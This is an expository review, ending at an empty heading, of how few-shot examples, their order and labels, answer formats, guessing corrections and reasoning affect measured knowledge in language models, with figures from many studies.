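Solved examples can bring out facts that a question alone does not. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave the largest GPT-3 model the LAMA facts as sentences to complete. The model got 23.5% right with no examples and 63.8% with eight. But examples also bias a model towards the answers they contain, and reordering the same examples can reduce a good score to chance. Many recent models that reason before answering score highest with no examples.

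### What an example adds

A prompt for judging film reviews might begin with "Subpar acting", labelled Negative, and "Beautiful film", labelled Positive. These examples show a model the task, the answer format and the available labels. They might also teach it something about telling positive reviews from negative ones, and only this would add to the knowledge in its weights. A score that depends on such teaching partly measures how well the model learns from a prompt, so it is not a clean lower bound on what the model knew beforehand.

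Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated showing from teaching by writing three versions of each prompt for 16 classification datasets:

- With correct labels, the examples can both show the task and teach it.
- With random labels, the examples still show the task, the format and the possible answers, but not which answer goes with which text.
- With arbitrary symbols such as digits as labels, and no instructions, the model can succeed only by working out from the examples what each symbol stands for.

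With random labels, even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about 10 points after eight examples, and scores barely rose with larger models or more examples. When symbols replaced the labels, small models did badly, but the largest GPT-3 model needed only 16 examples to match the score it got with correct labels. Large models therefore learn from the pairings. They may learn little, because a model that works out that 0 means a bad review must already be able to sort reviews by tone. Pan and colleagues accept that some of this learning may be linking the examples to concepts from training.

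The distinction is easier to draw for questions of fact. A model can't work out anyone else's birth year from Einstein's, so an example about Einstein can help only by clarifying the question or improving the model's guesses. Better guessing is a concern because, in Zhao and colleagues' four-example LAMA prompts, always copying the answer of one particular example would have scored between 10.7% and 15.6%, depending on that example's position in the prompt.

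### Three biases

Zhao and colleagues traced much of GPT-3's instability to three biases. Most of their evidence comes from the 2.7-billion-parameter version and from SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews split evenly between positive and negative.

The model favours the most frequent label among the examples. A single example is the extreme case, because its label is the only one in the prompt. On DBPedia, where the model must choose one of 14 topics, accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because the model kept repeating that example's topic. When asked for facts after four examples, the model copied one of their answers 50.2% of the time, although this was correct only 24.7% of the time.

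The model also favours the most recent label, and this bias can outweigh its preference for the most frequent one. When the prompt gave three positive examples followed by a negative one, nearly 90% of the model's predictions were negative. On LAMA, it overused the last example's answer by 16.1 percentage points and the first example's by 8.5.

The third bias, towards common words, comes from the training text. GPT-3 predicted the topic "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although DBPedia contains equal numbers of both. On LAMA it often gave a common name such as "America" when the answer was obscure. Answers to expert-hard questions are often rare terms, so this bias probably hides more of a model's knowledge on those questions than on general tests.

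### Reversing two examples

One of Zhao and colleagues' prompts has a negative example that calls a film "fairly lame", then a positive one about a "quiet, introspective" independent film. With this prompt, the 2.7-billion-parameter model labelled 88.5% of the test sentences correctly. Swapping the two examples reduced accuracy to 51.3%.

Recency bias explains how this can happen. When half the test sentences are positive, accuracy is the average of the success rates on positive and negative sentences. With the negative example last, the model tends to answer "Negative". If it labelled every negative sentence correctly but only 2.6% of the positive ones, it would score 51.3%. Zhao and colleagues do not give the actual split, but orders that fail typically lead the model to give one label far more often than the other.

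A model that scores near chance may therefore still be able to tell the two kinds of review apart. With another prompt, the model assigned "Positive" a higher probability for positive reviews than for negative ones, but the probabilities were too high for both. Classifying a review as positive only when this probability was above 68%, instead of the usual 50%, gave an accuracy of 94%.

### Contextual calibration

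Finding the best cut-off normally takes labelled questions. Zhao and colleagues estimated it without labels by giving the model an input with no content, such as "N/A", after the same examples. An unbiased model would respond to this input by giving each label the same probability, so any difference measures the bias of that prompt.

Let p be the list of label probabilities for a real question, scaled to add up to 1, and let p_cf be the same list for the content-free input. The calibrated probabilities are

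q = softmax(W p + b), with W = diag(p_cf)⁻¹ and b = 0

The matrix W divides each label's probability by its probability for the content-free input. The softmax function then turns these ratios into probabilities without changing their order, so the predicted label is the one with the largest ratio.

After the "Subpar acting" and "Beautiful film" examples, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive and 38.2% of being negative. Suppose it then gives a review 55% for positive and 45% for negative. Dividing these by the "N/A" probabilities gives 0.89 and 1.18, so the calibrated answer is negative. With two labels, this correction moves the cut-off for a positive answer from 50% to 61.8%.

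In their main tests, Zhao and colleagues averaged over "N/A", a mask marker and an empty string. The table gives accuracy for the largest GPT-3 model.

| Test | No examples | No examples, calibrated | Eight examples | Eight examples, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 news topics) | 43.9% | 73.9% | 79.1% | 84.3% |
| TREC (6 question types) | 47.4% | 57.4% | 45.6% | 66.9% |
| DBPedia (14 topics) | 22.0% | 59.7% | 82.3% | 86.9% |
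| SST-2 (film reviews) | 71.6% | 75.8% | 95.6% | 95.3% |
| LAMA (facts) | 23.5% | 30.1% | 63.8% | 63.6% |

Calibration helps most when a model has to choose among several labels without examples. Eight examples slightly lowered the raw score on TREC but raised the calibrated score by almost 10 points. On LAMA, which tests facts, calibration added 6.6 points without examples and nothing with eight. Biased probabilities therefore explain only a small part of the 40-point gain from examples there. Most of that gain probably came from showing the model what kind of answer the sentence needed.

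### Twenty-four orders of four examples

Four examples can be arranged in 24 orders. In *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) tried all of them on models ranging from a small GPT-2 to GPT-3. On film reviews, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 had an accuracy above 90% with some orders and near 50% with others.

Accuracy varied less with larger models, but only on easy tasks. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.6 points on film reviews but 7.3 points on sorting sentences into subjective and objective. Adding examples raised average accuracy but did not reliably reduce the variation.

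Good orders did not carry over between models. The 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 scored 88.7% with one order, but the next smaller version scored 51.6% with the same order. Across the 24 orders, the rank correlation between the scores of the 2.7-billion and 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 models was 0.05, so the ranking for one model was almost useless for predicting the ranking for the other. Patterns of labels, such as alternating positive and negative, did not carry over either. Two models tested with the same fixed prompt may therefore score differently because the order suits one of them better.

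Most of the failing prompts produced very unbalanced answers, and Lu and colleagues used this to choose an order without labelled questions. Their method has three steps:

1. The model continues the prompt under every order, which produces new, invented examples. The evaluator keeps the texts and throws away their labels.
2. Under each order, the model labels all of these texts.
3. The evaluator ranks the orders by the entropy of the predicted labels, −Σ p(v) log p(v), where p(v) is the share of texts that received label v.

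Entropy is highest when the labels are evenly spread. With two labels and base-2 logarithms, it is 1 for an even split and 0.29 for a split of 95% to 5%. A second version of the method calculates the entropy of the model's probabilities for each text and then takes the average, which penalises orders that make the model overconfident.

Across 11 tasks, selection by entropy improved accuracy by a relative 13% on average. For the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 on film reviews, it raised average accuracy from 66.8% to 81.8%, close to the 86.1% that selection with the test labels would have given. For the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, it raised the average only from 78.0% to 80.2%, compared with 89.8% using the test labels. The method also assumes that the true labels are fairly balanced, so it would tend to reject the best prompts on a test where nine answers in ten are the same.

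### Examples with wrong labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels of the examples with random ones and found that performance fell only slightly. They tested six models, with 16 examples per prompt, on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. Random labels lowered performance by 0–5 points for nearly all models, with averages of 2.6 on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. In most cases the models still did clearly better than without examples.

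Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing their texts with unrelated sentences lowered performance by 3–16 points in most settings. When the models had to produce a label directly, replacing the labels with random English words lowered performance by 5–16 points. When the examples contained only texts or only labels, the models performed about as well as they did without examples, or worse.

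If wrong labels in the prompt barely lower accuracy, the model must have learned the link between texts and labels in training, and the examples only help it apply what it knows. The few-shot score is then a lower bound on existing knowledge, and the gap between it and the zero-shot score reflects knowledge that the zero-shot prompt failed to elicit. Min and colleagues drew much the same conclusion, writing that models gain a zero-shot capacity in training that simple zero-shot accuracy does not always reveal.

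However, results varied widely around these averages. Min and colleagues reported that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 14 points on a financial dataset. In *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, Kim and colleagues (2022) fitted a straight line to accuracy against the percentage of correct labels on 17 datasets. In their setting, each percentage point of wrong labels lowered accuracy by 0.31 points on average. On a hate-speech dataset, GPT-J scored about 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. Where labels made little difference, the model had often failed at the task even with correct ones.

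Kim and colleagues also proposed a measure of how much of the benefit of examples depends on correct labels:

(accuracy with correct labels − accuracy with random labels) / (accuracy with correct labels − accuracy without examples)

If a model scores 80% with correctly labelled examples, 70% with randomly labelled ones and 40% with no examples, correct labels account for 10 of the 40 points gained, or a quarter. The other 30 points come from showing the model the task, the format and the possible answers.

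Larger models depart further from the original finding. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), a study led by Google researchers, reversed every label in the examples of two-way classification tasks. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while small models changed little. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise argues that small models stay tied to the ordinary meanings of the labels. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that reversed labels usually made LLaMA and Falcon models significantly worse too. Training to follow instructions weakened the effect. The accuracy of Google's base model PaLM fell as low as 31% with reversed labels, but its instruction-trained version never did worse than guessing.

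These results refute the claim that models ignore the labels in the examples, but they do not show that correct labels supply the knowledge. A model that could not tell the two classes apart would score about 50% regardless of the labels. To score 22.5%, text-davinci-002 had to give the opposite of the right answer 77.5% of the time, which it could do only by telling the classes apart. Kim and colleagues' ratio does not show that correct labels supply the knowledge either, because random labels can mislead a model that already knows the answers. The ratio is best read as an upper limit on what the model learned from the correct pairings.

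### Facts without a question

Wu, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, left out the question and used only examples. A prompt testing whether a model knows Einstein's birth year might read "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein", for the model to continue. The general form is x₁ y₁ … xₙ yₙ x, where each x is a subject, each y is its answer, and the last x is the subject under test. They settled on 50 examples. In their main test, the model counts as knowing a fact if it gives the right answer a higher probability than each of 99 alternatives from the same relation.

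They prefer this to a free choice of prompts for several reasons. A prompt can give away part of the answer. For the relation "position held", an earlier study had found that "is elected" worked better than "has the position of", but "elected" also rules out unelected posts such as professor. An evaluator who picks the best of an unlimited number of prompts may also overfit to the test. A prompt with instructions tests how well a model understands them as well as what it knows, and prompts tuned to one model make comparisons with others unfair.

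Wu and colleagues compared the method with prompts from that earlier study on 12 relations and four open models. When the models wrote their answers freely, they gave 61% of the facts with the list of examples, compared with 45% with hand-written prompts and 32% with prompts mined automatically from text. When the models chose among 100 options, the figures were 78%, 71% and 50%. The lead over hand-written prompts shrank from 16 points to 7, which suggests that more than half of the original lead came from showing the models the form of the answer.

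Leaving out the wording seems to matter less than adding the examples. For one relation, Wu and colleagues put phrases back between each subject and its answer without changing the number of examples. Results were about as good, or somewhat worse for some models. A bare list of subjects and answers has the advantage of leaving the evaluator fewer choices to make.

Examples need to be correct when they are the only indication of the question. Given the example "Albert Einstein 1879", Llama-2-7B gave 2007 as the birth year of the physicist Peter Grünberg. After four correct pairs it gave 1939, the correct year, but when three of the four dates were false it went back to 2007. False dates did no harm when the prompt included the words "was born in". Replacing 40 of 200 examples with invented people had little effect on the surrounding answers, but giving 40 real Nobel laureates false birth years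 made those answers much worse. This helps reconcile the findings on random labels, since wrong examples do most damage when nothing else in the prompt specifies the task.

The method can still overstate what a model knows, because fifty examples of one relation show which answers are common, and this improves guessing. One of the largest gains over hand-written prompts was on the position a player fills in a team, which has few likely answers. Accuracy there rose from 17% to 43%. Running the method on false facts, as Yin and colleagues did with theirs, would show how much of the gain comes from guessing.

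Wu and colleagues also found that chat models nearly always scored lower than the base models they came from, and concluded that instruction training reduces how much knowledge can be extracted. But a bare list of pairs suits a base model, which continues text, so some of the drop may be another case of the prompt failing to draw out what the model knows.

### Order and selection in recent models

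Order and selection now matter far less than in the GPT-3 experiments, at least for average scores. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and 14 open models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters in *Order Matters*. They combined ten sets of examples with ten orders on tests of topic classification, academic knowledge and mathematics. Scores had an average standard deviation of 2.0 points when only the order changed and 2.3 when only the examples changed. If scores are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of ten orders would typically be about 6 points apart. With GPT-3, Zhao and colleagues found that accuracy on film reviews ranged from 54.3% to 93.4% when they reordered four examples.

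Larger models' scores generally varied less, but GPT-5 nano's still varied by 2.3 points with the order of the examples and 2.0 points with their selection. Li and colleagues did not test the full GPT-5 or any Claude model. Good orders were specific to a test. The best order for GSM8K did no better than an average order on MATH, a harder set of problems, and vice versa. Using held-out labelled questions to choose an order worked well within a single test.

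Correct examples can lower a score if they are poorly matched to the questions. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) rewrote film reviews so that "I can say … that this film is wonderful" became "I can't say …", and changed the label to match. With 32 examples in the prompt, replacing ordinary reviews with rewritten ones consistently lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, in some cases below the zero-shot score. They attribute the drop to a change in the kind of question the prompt implies will come next. After many negated sentences, a model may treat ordinary reviews as if they were negated too. Accuracy fell more in smaller models and on harder tasks.

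Examples help most when a task depends on a convention that a short description does not fully convey. In *Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?* (Pittman, Medina-Santos and colleagues, 2026), models marked which words in a patient's description of a picture were informative under a clinical scoring scheme. A written definition alone was not enough. With examples, three models of 7–8 billion parameters reached F1 scores of 0.776 to 0.817 (F1 combines the share of marked words that are correct with the share of correct words that the model finds). But marking every word as informative would score about 0.77 on the full set of transcripts, and the models marked too many words. The examples may therefore have taught them less about the scheme than the improvement suggests.

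### When no examples work better

For mathematics, evaluators often use examples with worked solutions, a method called chain-of-thought prompting. It began as a way to make models reason before answering, which many models now do without examples. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the examples still help, using three open models from 2024 and school math problems from GSM8K. The table compares the highest accuracy found with 1 to 16 examples with the accuracy of two prompts without examples.

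| Model | Problem only | With "Let's think step by step" | Examples from the dataset | Examples written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral 7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% | 85.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% | 91.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% | 84.4% |

Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, lost almost 10 points when the prompt included solutions from the dataset. Its developer had published a score of 77.1%, which understates what the model can do when given only the problem. Examples in the model's own style removed nearly all of the loss, so the loss probably came from having to imitate another style of solution. Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model, did need prompting to reason before answering, but a single sentence worked slightly better than the dataset's examples.

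Other studies of recent models had similar results. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) concludes that worked examples mainly help strong models produce output in the expected format and do not improve their reasoning. In *ReJump* (2025), giving Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 up to three solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did not consistently raise their accuracy on MATH-500.

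The losses are larger in models trained to reason at length. *From Harm to Help* (2025) covers five open reasoning models, and all did worse with worked examples. On the 2025 problems of AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16% and three by up to 35%. On the hardest part of GPQA, one example lowered it by 1–5% and three by 4–8%. An evaluator who adds examples out of habit will therefore underestimate such models on expert-level questions.

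One possible reason these models need fewer examples is that reasoning helps them use a written description. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) measured the value of a description as the number of extra examples that would reduce a model's error by the same amount. They used an artificial task in which the model predicts a number from d inputs and must work out the weight of each input. A reliable description that gives the weights with precision c, the inverse of their variance, leaves an error of d/c. With t examples and no other information, the error is d/(t − d − 1). These errors are equal when t = c + d + 1, so with five inputs and a precision of 100, the description is worth about 106 examples.

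A task description is worth much less if it may be about a different task. With a 10% chance of this, even the most precise description is worth fewer than five examples on its own, although examples that confirm it restore most of its value. Without reasoning, every language model that Nguyen and colleagues tested made far too little use of precise descriptions, but most came close to the best possible predictions when they used reasoning.

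Base models are harder to test without examples. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes one such model, reports that longer worked solutions in the prompt generally raised scores on MATH-500. It tests harder problems without examples, because examples can limit how long a model reasons, and samples many answers to each problem. This worked well for some base models, including one from the Qwen3.5 family, but GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much worse without examples. A comparison of base models, with or without examples, can therefore understate some models' abilities much more than others'.

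## The form in which the answer is given

A model that knows the capital of Australia can still be marked wrong if it picks the wrong letter or writes "Canberra" in a form that the scoring program cannot parse. Such errors make a prompted score a looser lower bound on what the model knows. When Canberra is one of only four options, a model can also be marked right by guessing, and correct guesses can raise the score above what the model knows, so that it is no longer a lower bound.

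### Four ways of taking an answer

Evaluators take answers in four main ways, and each demands something of the model besides knowledge:

- Choosing a letter. The prompt lists the options with letters, and the model gives one of them. It has to compare the options and connect the one it prefers with the right letter.
- Scoring the option text. The prompt contains only the question, and the evaluator checks how probable each option is as a continuation, usually adjusting for length. The model has to expect the answer in the option's exact words.
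- Free writing. The model has to produce the answer with no candidates in view and state it precisely enough for a grader to recognise it.
- Direct reading of probabilities. The evaluator asks no question and compares two pieces of text, such as "The capital of Australia is Canberra" and the same sentence with "Sydney". The model only has to predict text, but common words have an advantage.

*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared answers given as letters with answers given as option text on 22 open models. The table gives average accuracy without demonstrations on six of the paper's tests.

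| Test | What it asks for | Letter | Option text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | academic knowledge | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| ARC-Challenge | school science | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge | 69.4% | 39.7% |
| HellaSwag | the best ending for a passage | 34.4% | 70.8% |
| PIQA | the right way to do a physical task | 60.3% | 78.0% |
| WinoGrande | the word that fits a gap | 58.1% | 65.6% |

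A question that begins "Which of the following" is hard to answer when the prompt leaves out the options, which explains part of the lead for letters on the knowledge tests. HellaSwag instead involves continuing a passage, which a base model learns to do in training. The base version of Mistral Small, with 24 billion parameters, scored 25.2% on HellaSwag by letter, which is chance level, and 81.0% by option text. One demonstration raised its letter score to 74.6%, and two raised it to 81.4%. The model could already tell good endings from bad ones, but its letter answers did not show this without an example.

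### Choosing a format for each question

Since neither format suits every question, Lee and colleagues tried to pick the better one for each. They ran a model on training questions in both formats. If it was right in only one, they labelled the question with that format, provided the right answer also had a higher probability there. If it was right in both, they labelled the question with the format in which the top option led the runner-up by a clearly larger margin. They dropped all other questions. They then trained a small text classifier on these labels and used it to choose the format for each test question.

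This raised average accuracy by 7.4 points on PIQA, 7.0 on WinoGrande and 5.7 on HellaSwag, compared with the better fixed format for each test. It made less than a point of difference on five other tests and lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on MMLU. When people assigned the labels based on the grammar of the question, accuracy fell on eight of the nine tests.

The large gains may not be real. Lee and colleagues list the classifier's inputs as the question, the options and "the index of the answer". If that index is the position of the correct option, the classifier can exploit it. On PIQA, which has two options, Llama 3.2 1B scored 76.7% by option text and 49.1% by letter, which is about what it would get by always choosing the same letter. If it does that, it is right whenever that letter is correct, so a classifier that knows the correct position can use the letter format for those questions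 and option text for the rest. The expected score is then 49.1% + 50.9% × 76.7%, or 88.1%, and the reported score is 88.4%. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 8B on HellaSwag gives 83.9%, against a reported 83.6%. Until someone repeats the experiment without the index, its results are weak evidence that fixed formats hide knowledge.

### Letters and positions

Models also favour some positions in a list over others. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, reordered the options to help or hinder GPT-4 as much as possible. On abstract algebra questions from MMLU, it scored 57% with the original order, 27% with the least favourable orders and 80% with the most favourable.

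The 80% is not a fair upper limit, because the tester has to know the right answer to choose the order of the options. A model that knew nothing and always chose A could score anywhere from 0% to 100% on the same test, depending on that order.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka argue that the order of the options decides the answer mainly when a model is uncertain between its leading choices. They had GPT-4 rank the options for each algebra question, and the right answer was in its top two 72% of the time. When they deleted the other two options, accuracy stayed at 57%. Order also had a larger effect on tests where models made more errors. The effect should therefore be large on difficult expert-level questions, where some of it will reflect a real lack of knowledge.

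The order of the answer options still affects newer open models, as consistency tests by Kamal and colleagues showed. A simple remedy is to ask each question several times, with the right answer equally often in each position. Calderon and colleagues asked each multiple-choice question eight times, with the right answer twice in each of the four positions. A model that always chose A would get only two of the eight right, so it could not pass any question by majority.

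### Answers that a program cannot read

Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, put questions from seven tests into five templates that asked for the answer in different forms. One template asked for JSON, a structured data format, with no extra markup, but Microsoft's Phi-4 began 85.3% of its replies to it with a code-block marker. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of the replies, and accuracy was 0.7%. On average over the seven tests, the gap between the best and worst templates was 76 points for Phi-4 and 2 points for Qwen2.5 72B.

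Mehta cut off every reply after 24 tokens, which may have stopped some replies before they reached the answer. The cutoff probably exaggerates the problem, but an evaluator who saw only the 0.7% figure would badly misjudge Phi-4.

It is safer to count unreadable replies as wrong, because the score then remains a valid lower bound, even if a loose one. Leaving them out can inflate the score if a model's unreadable replies are mostly to hard questions. It is also safer to report how many there were, and to change the template or the grader if there were many.

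### Questions about language

A question can also require a skill that the evaluator did not mean to test. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of testing a model's knowledge of English. The direct method checks whether the model gives "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied". The other asks the model whether each one is a good sentence of English and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". To pass the second test, the model has to apply the rule of grammar and also report the result.

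"Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models" (Hu and Levy, 2023) reports four experiments on word prediction, plausibility and grammar, using six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. It compares asking a model questions with reading the model's probabilities directly. The direct method nearly always gave the best results. The more a question differed from predicting the next word, the less its results agreed with those of the direct method. Models that performed above chance did better when one prompt showed both sentences being compared than when they were asked about each separately.

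Hu and Levy conclude that failing such questions is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the rule. They suggest treating the probabilities as the model's competence and its answers to questions as its performance, a distinction linguists draw for people. They also discuss an objection from the linguist Roni Katzir, who argues that a language model's behaviour directly reflects its competence because more time or resources would not help it correct an error. Later results on reasoning, discussed below, count against this objection.

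The experiments used old models and no demonstrations, though demonstrations might have narrowed the gap. They left out ChatGPT and GPT-4 because OpenAI did not provide their token probabilities, and lack of access to these probabilities still limits the method in practice. For facts, reading probabilities directly is also subject to the bias towards common words that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3.

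### Correcting for guesses

Options can also raise a score through lucky guesses. If a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions and guesses blindly among m options on the rest, its accuracy a is

a = k + (1 − k) × 1/m

Subtracting 1/m from both sides gives a − 1/m = k × (1 − 1/m), and so

k = (a − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

If a model answers 40% of four-option questions correctly, k is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75, or 20%. Out of 100 questions, the model knows the answers to 20 and guesses 20 of the other 80 correctly. k includes only the knowledge that this prompt and format draw out.

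The formula fails when the guesses are not blind. If this model could rule out two wrong options on every question it did not know, it would get half of the 80 right and score 60%, and the formula would give 47% instead of 20%. If tempting wrong options led it to guess only 10% of the 80 correctly, it would score 28%, and the formula would give 4%. The correction also applies only to the total, so it cannot show which right answers were guesses.

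### Options that give the answer away

Right and wrong options often differ in ways that have nothing to do with the question. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained the small model Qwen3 4B to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where guessing gives 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and they suggest that wrong options written by language models are easier to spot. On HellaSwag, the trained model picked the right ending 87% of the time without reading the passage. A high HellaSwag score, in either format, is therefore poor evidence that a model understands the passage.

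These figures show how much the options reveal about the answer, which may be more than a model uses in an ordinary test. Without the special training, Qwen3 4B scored 23% on the MMLU-Pro options. Models also differ in how well they use such clues. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) reports an 18-point gap between GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet on legal questions when neither model was given the question.

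News provides a different test, because a model cannot have learned about events after its training. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, tested chatbots on five-option questions about BBC reports published the same day. With web search turned off, the models got 51–61% right, where blind guessing would give 20%. By the formula, they would know 39–51% of the answers. Some of the questions concerned older background facts, but much of this score must come from judging which option sounds most likely.

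### The same questions without options

Hiding the options prevents all of this, but someone then has to mark the written answers. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching, in which a second model decides whether the reply means the same thing as a reference answer. They tested it on Qwen2.5 7B's answers to the hardest problems in MATH, which a program can check exactly. The table shows how well each method agreed with that program, using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

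| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Written answer, matched to the reference by a 1.7-billion-parameter model | 0.97 |
| Written answer, judged by DeepSeek-V3 without the reference | 0.72 |
| Each option judged true or false on its own | 0.43 |
| Choosing a letter | 0.26 |
| Scoring the option text | 0.07 |

Of the letter format's errors, 85% were cases where the model got credit for a problem it could not solve unaided. Judging the options one at a time gave a total of about 50%, close to the 52% from matching, but the model often got credit for different problems. The option-text format did worst, probably because the model had no chance to work out the solution.

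In this 2025 test, scores on GPQA Diamond, the most carefully checked part of GPQA, fell by more than 20 points when the answer options were removed, and the best model got 60%. The comparison covers only questions that are still clear without options and have a single answer. Annotators kept 126 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. For MMLU-Pro, an automatic filter first removed more than half of the 12,000 questions, and annotators kept 493 of the 800 they checked. The remaining questions include a larger share of science and mathematics than the original tests, so the results may not hold for other subjects.

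*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 670 problems in atmospheric science. Models either chose one of four options or wrote a program to compute the answer. In the table, multiple-choice scores are corrected for guessing, and computed answers count as correct if they are within 20% of the reference answer.

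| Model | With options, raw | With options, corrected | Computed | Gap after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 61.9% | 30.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 45.8% | 38.3 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 53.0% | 20.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.0% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 20.8 points |

The correction removes little of the gap because the models were not guessing blindly. When a model had calculated a badly wrong value, it often chose the nearest listed option. Faulty answer keys also contributed to the gap, and removing the affected problems reduced the corrected gap to 12–27 points. Writing a program is an extra demand, but the stronger models scored about the same with code as with ordinary prose on a related set of problems.

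Suzgun and colleagues found a smaller gap in their news test. On 850 pairs of questions from one day in April 2026, the chatbots averaged 86.9% with answer options and 70–71% without them. Correcting for blind guessing lowers the 86.9% to 83.6%, so guessing accounts for about 3 of the 16 points. The gap ranged from 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini, and the models ranked the same in both formats. The chatbots could search the web, so the scores reflect their ability to find facts more than their memory.

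In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 11,842 multiple-choice questions in several formats. The open model GLM4-9B got 62.6% right as true-or-false questions, 47.7% as multiple choice and 26.6% as open questions. Corrected for guessing, the true-or-false score falls to 25%, close to the open score. Extra training on multiple-choice questions raised the multiple-choice score to 53.2% but left the open score at 26.6%, so the model had apparently become better at the format without recalling more.

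GLM4-9B solved 76.7% of the questions in at least one of four formats, which included true-or-false and fill-in-the-blank, and 12.1% in all four. The higher figure assumes that the best format is chosen for each question. It can also include lucky guesses, since blind guessing on the true-or-false version alone would get about half of the questions right.

Answer options do not always help a model. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) removed them from a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs. Reasoning models then scored substantially higher, while Qwen3 8B without reasoning fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. When given options, the reasoning models had tended to look for a way to justify one of them instead of working through the story.

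### Room to reason before answering

BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from 2022, gave early evidence that requiring an immediate answer can hide much of what a model is able to do. On one task, a puzzle about who is telling the truth, Google's PaLM models stayed at the chance level of 50% at every size when the demonstrations gave only the answers. When the demonstrations reasoned step by step, accuracy rose with model size from about 45% to nearly 100%.

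Reasoning can also help a model recall a single fact, which is harder to explain than the benefit of writing out the steps of a puzzle like this. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) tested three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Reasoning improved recall for all three on both sets of factual questions. On SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, questions that needed several steps did not clearly benefit more than simple ones, although there were too few multi-step questions for a firm conclusion.

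Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This meaningless text raised accuracy from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a set of simpler questions. A single "Let me think." helped less than the repeated version, which suggests the extra computation matters, not just the switch to reasoning mode. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit shrank beyond about 2,000 tokens of filler.

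Real reasoning did better than filler, largely because it brought up related facts. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts, removed statements that gave the answer to the question, and put the rest in a prompt with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the gain from reasoning. The remaining facts could still mention the answer in another context, so they may have helped partly by narrowing the candidates. Recalling facts also has a risk, as answers were more often wrong when the reasoning contained false facts.

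In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model could reproduce from the source passage but could not recall directly. It helped most with obscure facts and with questions that reversed the order of the original text. Even models trained to reason may not do so fully on questions of fact. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding "think step-by-step" raised recall for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B by 1.1 points on one test and 1.3 on another, but did not help on mathematics.

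A multiple-choice score is weaker evidence of what a model knows when the model can reason after seeing the options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks. Large models that reasoned after seeing the options tended to do significantly better than they did when answering in free text, because they exploited information in the options. When models could reason only before seeing the options, multiple choice remained a good guide to their performance without options.

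### Known or worked out

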